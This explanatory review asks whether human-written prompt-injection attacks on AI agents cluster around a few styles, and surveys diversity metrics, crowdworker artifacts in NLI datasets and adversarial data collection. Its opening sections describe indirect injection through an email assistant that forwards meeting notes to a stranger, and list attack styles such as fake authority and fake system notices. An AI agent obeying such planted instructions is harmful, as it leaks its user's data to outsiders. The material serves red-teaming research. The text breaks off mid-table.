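# Do human-written attacks on AI agents cluster around a few styles?

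## What an attack style is and how clustering is measured

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to act on someone's behalf, such as by sending email, editing code or browsing the web. Red teaming means attacking a system with permission to find its weaknesses before others exploit them. People do much of the red teaming of agents, often in public competitions with cash prizes, and developers reuse the successful attacks to test and train later models. If people keep writing the same few kinds of attack, those tests and that training will miss the rest. Whether attacks appear to cluster in this way depends a good deal on how one defines a kind of attack and measures clustering.

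The typical attack on an agent is a prompt injection, a text that makes a model follow an attacker's instruction. It works because a model reads its developer's rules, its user's request and any document it opens as one run of text, and does not reliably distinguish the instructions from the material. An injection is direct if the user types it and indirect if someone plants it in material that the agent reads. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, use the running example of an attacker who wants an email assistant to send meeting notes to an outside address. Suppose the user asks the assistant to summarise the morning's messages, and one message, from a stranger, contains a sentence asking the assistant to forward the notes. If the assistant forwards them, an indirect injection has worked. If the user had typed the request, against the employer's rules, the injection would have been direct.

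### Style, goal and delivery

An attack style is the way an attack text is built to persuade or confuse the model, apart from its goal and how it reaches the model. In the email case, the goal is to leak the notes and the delivery is a stranger's message. With both fixed, the attack text could still be a bare order, claim to come from the head of the company, imitate an automatic system notice, place the request inside a story, or put it in another language. The claim to come from the head of the company could also appear in a calendar entry aimed at deleting a file, which would change the goal and delivery but not the style.

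Damianakis and Psounis also leave the search method (whether a person or a program found the text) out of their definition. This matters when comparing people with machines, because if "written by hand" were itself a style, human attackers would cluster by definition.

Much of the older literature does not separate style from goal and delivery. When the same two researchers collected 1,488 categories from 44 earlier schemes for sorting attacks, 709 of them concerned something other than how the text was built. A count of such categories can therefore show a lot of variety that has nothing to do with style. In *ASPIRE*, He, Mitra and colleagues (2026) show that variety in style can differ from variety in goal. Their automated red-teaming system labels each test with a consequence, a method and an environment, which correspond roughly to goal, style and delivery. They ran it with four different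 language models as the attacker and scored the variety among confirmed attacks from 0 (everything of one type) to 1 (an even spread). Across the four models, the score for methods stayed between 0.76 and 0.80, while the score for consequences ranged from 0.59 to 0.90.

### Four claims about clustering

"Human attacks cluster around a few styles" can mean at least four things:

- A few styles make up most of the attempts.
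- A few styles make up most of the successes.
- A few people supply most of the successes.
- Many attacks are near-duplicates, differing from another attack by only a few words.

Any of these can be true without the others. Attempts and successes are the most likely to show different patterns, because nearly all attempts fail. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a month-long competition in which almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts against agents. Some 62,000 succeeded, or roughly 3%. A count of styles across all attempts is therefore mostly a count of failures. Thousands of beginners might repeat one famous trick without success, while the successful attacks are spread over many styles. It is just as possible that people try many styles but the model is vulnerable to only one, so the successes cluster. That clustering would reflect the model's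 weakness and would be little evidence of how imaginative the attackers were.

A few skilled attackers could produce most of the successful attacks and still use every style. But someone who finds a template that works, and who competes for prizes that depend on the number of successes, has a good reason to reuse it with small changes. The 2025 competition gave some of its prizes for quantity, and its organisers found groups of successful attacks with almost the same text, each group effective on at least five different goals and at least two models. They also report that most attacks were closely tailored to one goal and one model. Tailored attacks with few near-duplicates can still share a style, because an attacker can rewrite every name and detail for a new scenario and still rely on the same fake authority.

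Whether attackers use "few" styles depends on the comparison. Five styles could be few against a list of thirty known styles, but many next to an automated attacker that uses two. One possible comparison is with people who write other kinds of text on request. They also repeat themselves, so some repetition among attackers is expected. Another is with automated attackers, which may use even fewer styles than humans. A third is with a list of known styles. Such lists draw partly on attacks that people have already written, so they leave out styles nobody has thought of and make human attackers look more complete than they are. A list can also include styles that don't work on the model being attacked, in which case even an attacker who uses every style that works won't cover the whole list.

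### Counting styles

The simplest way to measure clustering is to label each attack with a style and report the fraction that belongs to the one, two or three most common styles. This fraction is easy to understand, but it doesn't show how the remaining attacks are spread across the other styles.

The effective number of styles uses the whole distribution of attacks across styles. It is exp(H), where H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ is the Shannon entropy and pᵢ is the share of attacks in style i. The exponential makes the result behave like a count, so eight equally common styles give 8, and attacks that all share one style give 1. Ecologists use the same formula to count species.

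If 100 successful attacks are split 70, 10, 10 and 10 among four styles, the large style contributes −0.7 × ln 0.7 = 0.250 to the entropy, and each small one contributes −0.1 × ln 0.1 = 0.230. The sum is 0.940, and exp(0.940) is about 2.6, so the collection is as varied as one with about 2.6 equally common styles.

Suppose the 70 attacks are one person's near-duplicates. If they count as a single attack, 31 attacks remain, and the most common style becomes the rarest, with 1 attack compared with 10 in each of the other three. The entropy rises to 1.206 and the effective number to about 3.3.

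Both figures are correct, but the 2.6 describes the texts a developer would have on file and presumably train on, while the 3.3 is closer to the number of separate ideas people had. A researcher who wants to know whether people converge should prefer the second figure, or count each person at most once per style, so that one person's many entries aren't mistaken for agreement among many people. Damianakis and Psounis faced this problem and left a large email-assistant competition out of their main frequency counts, because its near-duplicates would have dominated them.

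The effective number belongs to a family of measures that differ in how much weight they give common styles. The general formula is (Σ pᵢ^q)^(1/(1−q)), where q is called the order. Order 0 counts the styles present, which gives 4 in the example. The Shannon version is the limit at order 1 and gives 2.6. Order 2 gives 1.9, and at infinite order only the largest style matters, which gives 1/0.7, or 1.4. An author can therefore correctly describe the same hundred attacks as "four styles" or "barely more than one", depending on the order. Small samples also affect the result, a problem familiar from ecology. A comparison of diversity measures in *How does variation in total and relative abundance contribute to gradients* lists a downward bias for every order below 2, including the Shannon version, so a short list of attacks will tend to look more clustered than the population it came from.

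Entropy is also commonly normalised by dividing H by its maximum, ln K, where K is the number of categories. He and colleagues used this form for the 0-to-1 scores above. They also report the Gini-Simpson index, 1 − Σ pᵢ², which is the chance that two attacks drawn at random belong to different categories. In the example, the same attacks have a normalised entropy of 0.68 if the list has four styles and 0.41 if it has ten, six of them unused.

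These formulas assume that each attack has exactly one style. Real attacks often combine several, such as a claim of authority inside a fake system notice, and then the shares add up to more than one. An analyst has to pick a main style for each attack, treat each combination as a separate style, or report how often each style occurs instead of the effective number.

### Measuring distance between texts

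Labelling attacks takes work and requires a list of styles, so many researchers measure variety directly from the texts. The crudest method counts shared runs of words. More often, researchers use embeddings, which are vectors that a language model computes from texts so that similar texts have vectors close together. The mean pairwise embedding distance is the average, over all pairs of attacks, of one minus the cosine of the angle between their vectors. It is zero when all the vectors point in the same direction.

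Even with perfect embeddings, the measure becomes less sensitive as the number of styles grows, which is a problem for a study of varied attackers. Suppose that texts in the same style are at distance 0 and texts in different styles are at distance 1. A large collection spread evenly over m styles then scores 1 − 1/m, which is 0.5 for two styles, 0.75 for four, and 0.875 for eight. Each doubling raises the score by half as much as the one before.

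In *The Vendi Score*, Friedman and Dieng (2022) proposed a measure that avoids this. The similarities between every pair of n texts form a table K, with ones on the diagonal. The eigenvalues λᵢ of K/n are never negative and sum to one. The Vendi score is exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ), which is the effective number with eigenvalues in place of shares. Two texts with similarity s have eigenvalues (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2, so they score 2 if they are unrelated (s = 0), 1.75 at s = 0.5, 1.22 at s = 0.9, and 1 if they are identical (s = 1). If texts are identical within a style and unrelated across styles, the Vendi score equals the effective number of styles.

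The Vendi score does not remove duplicates, however. Seventy copies of one text carry seventy times the weight of a single text and pull the score down, so the choice from the worked example still has to be made. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) extends the score to other orders. Low orders are more sensitive to rare items, and the infinite order is the most sensitive to duplicates.

The table shows the measures for the 100 successes, calculated using these idealised distances. The last row is coverage, the share of styles on a fixed list that have at least one successful attack.

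| Measure | All 100 successes | The 70 near-duplicates counted once |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the largest style | 70% | 32% |
| Effective number of styles | 2.6 | 3.3 |
| Mean pairwise distance | 0.48 | 0.71 |
| Vendi score | 2.6 | 3.3 |
| Coverage of a list of ten styles | 40% | 40% |

Actual embeddings fall far short of this ideal, mainly because they reflect a text's topic. Damianakis and Psounis grouped 4,663 attack templates by embedding and compared the groups with their style labels. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match, an ordinary embedding scored 0.36. The same model scored 0.51 when they instructed it to represent how a text is built. Even then, the wording of each source affected the grouping. Two templates from different sources with identical style labels landed in the same group 0.3% of the time, compared with 15% for random pairs. Distance between embeddings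 is therefore weak evidence about style. An attacker can produce attacks with distant embeddings by rewording one trick or applying it to many topics, and automated attackers rewarded for variety have learned to do roughly that.

Two papers partly remove the effect of an attack's goal on measured similarity. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, compares attacks only with others that pursue the same goal, and counts pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.95 as near-duplicates. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *AUTOPI*, which describes an automated attacker built to find varied attacks, replace the goal and any names with placeholders before they compute the vectors. The results still depend on the embedding model. AUTOPI and a rival called PIMiner tied at a Vendi score of 9.7 with one model, but with another PIMiner scored 13.9 and AUTOPI at most 11.8.

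In *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) tested 21 embedding-based measures of diversity on collections whose diversity was known. They distinguish how many categories a collection has (variety), how evenly it fills them (balance) and how different the categories are (disparity). They built series of 10,000-item datasets in which only one of these changed, and found that no measure responded to one component alone. Mean pairwise distance, the most common choice in the field, did worse than several other measures on both simulated data and real sentences, and Su and colleagues advise against using it. The Vendi score did better, and a graph-based entropy did best. The real sentences came from Wikipedia and varied by topic, so the ranking may not hold for attack styles, but the advice to choose an embedding that captures the kind of diversity being studied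 surely still applies.

### Equal numbers of successes, and the length of the list

Coverage is the measure that rewording cannot easily inflate, since a reworded attack still has the same style. It also captures the variety of attacks, which the attack success rate does not. In tests by He and colleagues, one version of their system only refined attacks it already had, and another only looked for new ones. The refining version succeeded in 45.5% of its tests and found 24 distinct combinations of consequence, method and environment. The exploring version succeeded in 40.0% and found 81.

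Coverage can only go up as successes accumulate. A random draw of 10 attacks from the 100 in the worked example includes, on average, three of the four styles. So if two attackers have the same habits but one has 10 successes and the other has 100, the second will tend to look more varied. For this reason alone, comparing the coverage of a few hundred human successes with that of tens of thousands from a machine would be meaningless. The standard correction, which ecologists call rarefaction, is to draw equal-sized random samples from each side many times and average the number of styles found. The Vendi score needs the same correction because its maximum is the number of texts.

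Even when samples are equal in size, the size chosen can change which set of attacks looks more varied. In one set of tests on simulated office and banking tasks, Damianakis and Psounis found that samples of 98 successful attacks covered an average of 22.9 techniques for AUTOPI and 20.4 for PIMiner, but in samples of eight, PIMiner led by 14.3 to 10.1. PIMiner's attacks each combine several techniques, so a few of them cover many techniques. A fair report gives the number of techniques covered at each sample size, or at least how many technique labels a typical attack has.

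How finely the list divides styles can matter more than any of this. If a stricter labeller splits the 70 attacks of the example into seven recognisable versions of ten each, the effective number rises from 2.6 to 10, because the attacks are now spread evenly across ten styles. A looser labeller who merges the three small styles gets 1.8. Published lists differ by at least as much. Damianakis and Psounis count five techniques in one earlier scheme and 29 in another, while their own has six classes, 34 techniques and 131 sub-techniques. Tava uses seven families and puts whatever fits none of them into "Other", so unrelated attacks can count as one style.

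Labellers agree less when a longer list of styles draws finer distinctions. In the AUTOPI study, three automated labellers of the same texts overlapped by 0.96 on classes, 0.90 on techniques and 0.84 on sub-techniques, where 1 is full agreement. No level of detail is the correct one, so saying that people use "five styles" means little without the list used to count them. A comparison is more reliable when the same labeller applies the same list to both sets of attacks and each set has the same number of successful attacks. It is more reliable still if the ranking is the same at the coarse and fine levels.

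## Traces that crowdworkers leave in ordinary language datasets

The suspicion that human attackers converge on a few styles comes in large part from datasets unrelated to attacks. In the 2010s, researchers began paying crowdworkers, people who do small online tasks for small fees, to write hundreds of thousands of short examples for training and testing language models. Other researchers later noticed that the workers had used so many of the same shortcuts that a model could often find the right answer without doing the task.

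The best-known case is natural language inference, in which a model is given a premise and a hypothesis and assigns one of three labels: entailment if the hypothesis must be true given the premise, contradiction if it can't be true, and neutral if it might be.

*A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) describes SNLI, a dataset of 570,152 sentence pairs. About 2,500 workers read photo captions without seeing the photos and wrote three new captions for each: one definitely true, one possibly true and one definitely false. The instructions illustrated all three with a caption about two dogs running through a field. The true example was "There are animals outdoors", the possible one had puppies running to catch a stick, and the false one had the pets sitting on a couch. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding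 through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) describes MultiNLI, which used much the same procedure with 387 workers to produce 433,000 pairs. Its workers started from sentences in ten kinds of text, including fiction, phone calls and government reports, instead of photo captions.

### Guessing the label without the premise

In 2018 two groups independently trained classifiers on the hypotheses and labels alone, without the premises. If the hypotheses held no trace of the label, a classifier could do no better than always choosing the most common label, which is right about 34% of the time on SNLI and 35% on MultiNLI. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, used a simple classifier based only on single words and pairs of neighbouring words, and got 67.0% on SNLI and 53.9% and 52.3% on MultiNLI's two test sets.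 Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, used a neural network and got 69.0% on SNLI and about 55% on MultiNLI.

Suppose the classifier is always right when a hypothesis contains a clue and otherwise guesses the most common label. Then a score of 67.0% means that about half of SNLI's hypotheses contain a usable clue. The same calculation gives a little over a quarter for MultiNLI.

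Many of the clues are single words. Contradictions in SNLI often contain "nobody", "no" or "sleeping", since a sleeping person is not doing what the caption describes. "Cat" also marks contradictions, probably because so many of the photos show dogs. Entailed hypotheses use general words, such as "animal" for a dog or "instrument" for a guitar. Neutral ones add a detail that the caption leaves open, with words such as "tall", "sad" or "favorite", or give a reason for what someone is doing. Length is also a clue, since the median neutral hypothesis in SNLI has nine words, while 60% of the entailed ones have seven or fewer.

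Poliak and colleagues ran the probe on ten datasets whose hypotheses were produced in different ways. On SNLI and MultiNLI, where people wrote the hypotheses, the classifier beat always guessing the most common label by 35 and 20 percentage points. On five other datasets, where people only judged pairs that researchers had assembled by other means, the gains were 0, 0, 0, 5 and 7 points. Most of the trace therefore seems to come from people writing the hypotheses. But a high score doesn't always come from human writing. In one of the three remaining datasets, the hypotheses came from templates, and the classifier still gained 21 points, partly because anyone can guess without a premise that experts are sentient and a campaign is not.

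A high score on this probe also doesn't show that people used few styles. The classifier measures how well words predict the label, and ten different tricks can predict it perfectly if people use all ten only for contradictions. If every worker wrote every sentence in the same style, whatever the label, that style would not help the classifier at all. Gururangan and colleagues describe the artifacts as diverse because even the most telling words are rare. None of the five words they found most typical of contradictions in SNLI appears in more than 3.2% of the contradictions. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) sorts the clues into three habits, one for each label: generalising for entailment, adding an intention for neutral, and negating for contradiction. As with attack styles, the same texts look more clustered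 when the categories are coarser.

Models learned the crowdworkers' habits. Gururangan and colleagues split the test examples by whether their classifier, which did not read the premise, had guessed the label correctly. Three leading models of the time, which did read the premise, scored 92% to 93% on the SNLI examples the classifier got right and 69% to 73% on those it got wrong.

Accuracy falls further when new examples break a crowdworker habit. In SNLI, 8.8% of entailed hypotheses use only words from the premise, compared with 0.2% of the others, and MultiNLI is similar. A model can therefore learn that shared words mean entailment. *Adversarial Analysis of Natural Language Inference Systems* (Chien and Kalita, 2019) tested one of the same three models on hypotheses that reuse the premise's words without following from it. The model got 1.6% of them right, compared with 76.8% of ordinary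 MultiNLI examples. The large version of BERT, a newer and much more broadly trained model, got 83% right, so the drop depends on the model as well as the data.

### A few prolific writers

Datasets can also look repetitive because a handful of people wrote most of them. Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, examined this in MultiNLI and two multiple-choice datasets, OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA. They trained a small version of BERT with and without a code identifying each example's writer. They then held out all examples from five minor contributors at a time, trained on everyone else's, and compared the results with those from a random split of the same size.

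| | OpenBookQA | CommonsenseQA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | 5,457 | 11,096 | 402,517 |
| Writers | 84 | 132 | 380 |
| Share written by the top five | 53% | 70% | 22% |
| Accuracy without the writer's identity | 52.2% | 53.6% | 82.9% |
| Accuracy with it | 56.4% | 55.3% | 84.5% |
| Change on unseen writers (points, five groups) | −23.3 to −12.4 | −9.5 to +6.5 | −4.6 to +2.5 |

Knowing the writer's identity raised accuracy on all three datasets, even though it should be irrelevant to the answer, but the gain on CommonsenseQA could be chance. The OpenBookQA groups were small, at roughly 44 to 131 questions each, and results varied a lot between runs, but scores fell by more than 12 points in all five groups.

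Some writers may write harder examples than others. To check this, Geva and colleagues took the most prolific writers and moved between 10% and 30% of each one's held-out examples into the training data, without making the training set larger. This should have changed accuracy little if the examples were just hard. Accuracy hardly changed on MultiNLI, but it rose by 10 to 20 points on the two question datasets, so the model's earlier errors there came mostly from not having learned the writers' personal habits.

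Crowdworkers' personal writing habits are evidence against their converging on a single style. A model could identify the five main CommonsenseQA writers from their text alone, with F1 scores (which combine the share of a writer's examples it found with how often its attributions to that writer were right) between 0.76 and 0.91. It may have relied partly on topic or punctuation, but people who had all settled on one way of writing would be much harder to tell apart. The dataset lacks variety largely because of who wrote it, and recruiting more people would help.

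MultiNLI is more interesting for a study of attackers. No one wrote more than 10% of it, and the model identified even the dataset's main writers poorly, with F1 scores below 0.5. Yet a classifier can still predict the labels from the hypotheses alone far more accurately than chance. Hundreds of people must have shared at least some of the habits that make this possible, and adding more people like them would not remove those habits.

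### Examples in the instructions

All the workers saw the same instructions. Gururangan and colleagues noticed that SNLI's sample answers already contain "animals", "outdoors" and a clause about purpose, all of which became clues to the label. The sample contradiction replaces running with sitting on a couch. Proebsting and Poliak (2025) found in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* that 81% of the SNLI hypotheses that mention a couch are contradictions. "Sleeping" may be a variation on the same example. "Nobody" has no counterpart in the sample answers, so workers probably arrived at it on their own.

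Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Blame the Annotator*, looked for this kind of copying in 14 datasets, mostly of questions and answers. For each dataset, they found the most common pattern of two or more words in the instruction examples and searched for it in what the workers wrote. On average, the pattern occurred in 72.7% of the instruction examples and about 60% of the collected data. In a dataset about how long events last, all three sample questions began with "how long", and so did 87.6% of the workers' questions. Workers sometimes used a pattern more often than the examples did. In a dataset called Quoref, questions asking for a name made up 36% of the examples and 57% of the training questions.

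These averages probably overstate the copying, because some of the patterns, such as "what" followed by any auxiliary verb, are so broad that they would match many questions people ask unprompted. A small experiment in the paper's appendix is better evidence. Parmar and colleagues asked graduate students to write questions for two of the tasks, with or without examples in the instructions, and received ten responses. With examples, 68% of the duration questions used "how long"; without them, 38% did. For Quoref's pattern, the figures were 32% and 8%. The students also used 10 distinct patterns on the duration task without examples and only 4 with them. Ten responses are very few, but the differences are large. Some of the repetition also came from the task itself, since 38% of the duration questions used "how long" even without examples.

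Copied patterns can make a model look better than it is. Parmar and colleagues took a numerical reasoning dataset and trained a model only on questions that followed the pattern in the instructions, "how many points, yards or field goals were there?" The model scored 75.7 out of 100 on other questions that followed the pattern and 31.8 on the rest. When trained on the full training set, it did about equally well on both.

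### Little reason to be original

These workers had little to gain from writing an unusual example. Vania, Chen and Bowman (2020) repeated the MultiNLI procedure in *Asking Crowdworkers to Write Entailment Examples* and paid 30 or 40 cents per hypothesis, whether it was subtle or obvious. Writers for SNLI and MultiNLI weren't trying to fool a model and didn't see a model's responses as they wrote. SNLI's guidance did forbid reusing the same sentence for many captions, but a worker could still write that someone was sleeping each time and change only the person. Poliak and colleagues also note that the procedure neither guided workers towards less obvious examples nor rewarded them for finding any.

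Attackers' circumstances differ from crowdworkers' in ways that could make their writing more varied or less. The obvious trick may fail, perhaps because the developer has already trained the model to resist it, and having to think of something else should produce more variety than SNLI did. Attacks also leave more room for invention than SNLI's hypotheses, which average eight words and describe a photo. But an attacker who finds a trick that works has a better reason to repeat it than any crowdworker had. Attackers probably also have personal habits and copy the examples they see, since people did both in quite different writing tasks. These datasets can't show whether the need to get past a model outweighs those tendencies. Datasets such as ANLI, whose writers had to find examples that a model got wrong, come closer to testing that.

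### Attempts to remove the artifacts

Deleting the easy examples doesn't work very well. Gururangan and colleagues point out that removing every contradiction containing "no" makes the word a clue for the other two labels.

In *SWAG*, Zellers, Bisk and colleagues (2018) used a more systematic method, adversarial filtering, to build a dataset in which a model picks the most likely next event in a video from four endings. The right endings came from real captions, and a language model wrote 1,023 candidate wrong endings for each question. The researchers trained classifiers on part of the data to recognise the real endings by style alone. In the rest, they replaced wrong endings that the classifiers spotted easily with ones that fooled them. They then split the data again and repeated the process until the classifiers' accuracy was close to chance. The word-counting program that scored 67%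 on SNLI scored 29% on the filtered dataset, where chance is 25%.

BERT soon reached 86.7% on SWAG. When Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019), in *HellaSwag*, hid the context and showed BERT only the endings, it still scored 74.8%. SWAG's filter had removed the traces that its own fairly simple classifiers could detect, but BERT, a stronger model, found others. These traces came from the language model that wrote the wrong endings.

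Vania and colleagues had software pair existing sentences and paid crowdworkers only to label the pairs, not to write new sentences. This gave them about twice as many examples for the same money. Neither of their two pairing methods produced better training data than the human-written baseline, and they concluded that crowdworker writing was still the best option known.

Some newer datasets do better on the original probe. The models tested in *SEA-NLI* (2026), a dataset about Southeast Asian cultures, had F1 scores of 21% to 29% without the premise, below the 33.3% expected from random guessing. That is encouraging, although a model can also score that low by giving nearly every example the same label.

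Replacing the crowdworkers with language models made the artifacts worse. Proebsting and Poliak gave GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B almost exactly the instructions that SNLI's workers had received, for a third of SNLI's training captions. A classifier that saw only the hypotheses scored 72% on the human sentences and between 86% and 96% on the models'. Classifiers using only ten words were more than 60% accurate on each model's data, but barely beat guessing the most common label on SNLI. An earlier version of the study, *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (Proebsting and Poliak, 2024), reports that GPT-4 used the phrase "swimming in a pool" in more than 10,000 contradictions, over a fifth of all those it wrote.

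GPT-4 also used the workers' clichés. A classifier trained only on human sentences scored 88% on GPT-4's sentences, higher than on other human sentences. The models date from 2023, and each wrote its whole dataset from a single prompt, while SNLI combined the habits of about 2,500 people. The models might have compared more favorably with any one of those people.

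## Datasets written by people trying to fool a language model

In adversarial data collection, people try to write examples that a given model gets wrong. Unlike SNLI's crowdworkers, they have a model in the loop, meaning it answers each example as they write it, and they usually earn a bonus when it answers wrongly. Their task is closer to attacking an AI agent, but they can succeed with any wrong answer, while an attacker wants the agent to do something specific.

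### The collection loop

The best-known dataset of this kind is ANLI, which Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Adversarial NLI*. The task is the same as in SNLI, but with a longer passage as the premise. One round of collection goes like this:

1. A crowdworker receives a passage and a label, and writes a hypothesis that fits the label.
2. The model classifies the hypothesis, and the worker sees the probability it gave to each label.
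3. If the model was right, the worker tries again, up to five times in the first round and ten in later ones. If it was wrong, the worker explains why they think it failed.
4. Two other people check the label of each example that fooled the model, with a third to break ties. The researchers discard examples whose label remains in dispute.
5. The researchers train a new model on the collected examples and older data, and the next round starts against that model.

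The fourth step is essential because the easiest way to "fool" a model is to write an example with the wrong label. Workers earned the bonus only for successes that the checkers confirmed. The test sets contain only confirmed successes, while the training sets also include failed attempts.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model in the loop | BERT | RoBERTa | RoBERTa, with more training data |
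| Passages | Wikipedia | Wikipedia | Wikipedia, news, fiction, how-to guides and others |
| Examples collected | about 19,000 | about 47,000 | about 103,000 |
| Share that fooled the model and passed the check | 18.3% | 8.1% | 8.6% |
| Average tries per passage | 3.4 | 6.4 | 6.4 |

In the second and third rounds, Nie and colleagues trained several copies of RoBERTa, a stronger relative of BERT, and picked one at random for each turn so that writers couldn't exploit a quirk of a single copy. On Wikipedia passages alone, the success rate fell further in the third round, to 6.9%.

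Nie and colleagues call the untrained writers "remarkably creative" at finding weaknesses, which seems a fair description of their skill, since they kept finding errors in models that had already trained on the earlier rounds. But someone could do that with a few good tricks, so we can't judge from the success rates alone how varied the examples are.

ANLI's writers avoided the clues that gave away the labels in SNLI and MultiNLI. A model trained on those two datasets without seeing any premises scored between 29% and 33% on ANLI's three test sets, where chance is 33%. ANLI's writers did leave clues of their own, but weaker ones. When the training data included ANLI, the score without premises rose to 50%, 46% and 43% for the three rounds, compared with 71% on SNLI.

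The workers who wrote ANLI's examples also had personal habits, though these mattered much less than in OpenBookQA, one of the datasets that Geva and colleagues studied. Nie and colleagues reserved some workers' examples for the test set, so that no model could learn those workers' habits in training. Models that hadn't trained on ANLI scored about the same on these examples as on the full test set, which suggests that the examples were no harder than the rest. Three models trained on all of ANLI's training data scored 3 to 5 points lower on these examples than on the full test set. Nie and colleagues consider the difference negligible.

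### Types of reasoning in each round

In a follow-up paper, *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset*, Williams, Thrush and Kiela (2020) looked at what the successful examples had in common. A linguist spent several hundred hours labelling all 3,200 examples in the development sets, which contain only confirmed successes. The labels describe the kinds of reasoning a person needs to get the answer. They are the nearest equivalent here to attack styles, because they describe what in an example might confuse the model. A second linguist labelled 200 of the examples, and the two agreed on 92% of decisions about the broad types.

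| Type of reasoning | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside knowledge and plausibility | 58.4% | 62.7% | 63.9% |
| Numbers, dates and ages | 40.8% | 38.5% | 20.3% |
| Basic inferences, such as negation and synonyms | 31.4% | 41.2% | 50.2% |
| Tricky language, such as wordplay and hints | 29.5% | 29.1% | 25.6% |
| Working out who or what a word refers to | 24.5% | 29.4% | 27.5% |

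The columns add up to more than 100% because most examples need more than one type.

Williams and colleagues expected writers to explore many types at first and "ultimately converge" on those that were hardest for the current model. The shares of each type show a slight narrowing at most. If each label counts as one item, the effective number of types is 4.8 in the first two rounds and 4.5 in the third, out of a possible 5. But a list of five broad types can hardly show narrowing unless it is drastic.

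Most of the large fall in numerical examples probably came from a change in sources. The third round was the first to use news, how-to guides and fiction as well as Wikipedia, whose articles tend to open with dates. Numerical reasoning occurs in 39.7% of the examples based on Wikipedia, but in only 17.2% of those based on news, 10.5% of those based on how-to guides and 3.5% of those based on fiction. The fall also fits Williams and colleagues' prediction that writers move on as the model learns to handle numbers, but the share fell by only 2.3 points between the first two rounds, when the model changed and the passages all came from Wikipedia.

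The rise in basic inferences is better evidence that writers adapt, since 10 of the 19 points came between the first two rounds. Within the broad types, negation and word meanings also became much more common over the three rounds, wordplay increased after the first, and examples about one thing being part of another, such as Germany being in Europe, fell by half. The writers seem to have replaced some of their tricks as the model changed, without ending up with fewer.

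### Questions written against three models

ANLI's rounds differed in several ways at once, whereas *Beat the AI* (Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues, 2020) kept almost everything constant except the model. A writer reads a Wikipedia passage, asks a question about it and highlights the words that answer it. The model then has to find the same words, and the writer wins if the two answers share too few words. The three models were BERT, RoBERTa and BiDAF, which predates large pretrained language models. All three were trained on SQuAD, whose questions crowdworkers wrote without a model in the loop. Writers beat BiDAF 59.4% of the time, BERT 47.1% and RoBERTa 44.0%, and Bartolo and colleagues kept 12,000 successful questions for each model.

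They then labelled 100 questions from each dataset by hand. The passage stated the answer almost word for word for 57% of the SQuAD questions, but only 8% of those written against BiDAF. The adversarial questions used more paraphrase and were spread over many smaller types, including reasoning about space and time, which SQuAD's questions rarely need. Questions written against stronger models more often required outside knowledge or combining several facts. Comparisons became less common, falling from 11% of the questions written against BiDAF to 1% for BERT and 3% for RoBERTa. These counts are small, but they fit with other results in which BiDAF did far worse than the other two models on comparisons.

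On this evidence, having to fool a model made the questions more varied, but part of the effect may have come from the instructions, which also advised people not to reuse words from the passage. The longest run of words that a question shared with its passage averaged 3.0 words in SQuAD, 2.2 in questions written against BiDAF and 2.0 in those written against RoBERTa. Most of the drop appeared with BiDAF, a much weaker model than RoBERTa. The same pattern would appear if people were simply following the advice, which was the same for all three models.

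To see how much the datasets had in common, Bartolo and colleagues trained new copies of the models on 10,000 questions from each source. The table gives RoBERTa's scores out of 100, which measure how much its answers overlap with the correct ones. The last column is for a dataset of questions that people wrote independently of SQuAD and without testing them against a model.

| Training questions | SQuAD | Written against BiDAF | Written against BERT | Written against RoBERTa | NaturalQuestions |
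|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 82.8 | 53.8 | 34.0 | 22.1 | 62.8 |
| Written against BiDAF | 80.0 | 64.3 | 51.5 | 39.9 | 66.9 |
| Written against BERT | 75.1 | 60.7 | 49.8 | 38.8 | 63.6 |
| Written against RoBERTa | 72.1 | 57.1 | 49.5 | 41.0 | 61.6 |

When RoBERTa was trained on questions written to fool BiDAF, a weaker model, it scored 39.9 on questions written to fool RoBERTa. That is only slightly below the 41.0 it scored when trained on questions written to fool RoBERTa itself. People must therefore have used many of the same kinds of question against both models.

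Yet the training closed only about a third of the gap between RoBERTa's original score of 22.1 and the 73.7 that ordinary people scored on the same questions. If most of the questions had followed a few templates, the model should have improved more than that after training on 10,000 examples. This argument isn't conclusive, because some kinds of question may be hard to learn however often they come up.

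Training on questions aimed at stronger models also made RoBERTa worse at SQuAD. The drop disappeared when Bartolo and colleagues added the full SQuAD training set, and all the versions then scored between 86 and 87 on SQuAD.

Some of the successes depended on luck. Bartolo and colleagues retrained each model on the same data, changing only the random numbers used in training. The original models had, by design, got every question wrong, but the retrained copies got between 11% and 20% exactly right. A collection of successful attacks on one model probably also includes some that work only because of how that training run turned out.

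### Two controlled comparisons

SQuAD is an imperfect baseline for these questions because different people wrote it under different instructions. In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) instead randomly assigned 741 question writers to three groups. One group tried to fool the model BERT, another the model ELECTRA, and the third wrote questions without a model to fool. Everyone saw passages from the same pool and earned 75 cents per passage for writing five questions. Those facing a model earned another 15 cents for each question that fooled it, so they could double their pay.

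The design also makes it possible to separate what the writers did from what the model let through. For each passage, Kaushik and colleagues took the questions that had fooled the model, an equal number of random questions from the same group (whether or not they had fooled it), and an equal number from the group without a model. Each of the resulting development sets for BERT had 1,130 questions:

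| First word of the question | No model | Random questions from people trying to fool BERT | Questions that fooled BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| What | 37% | 44% | 52% |
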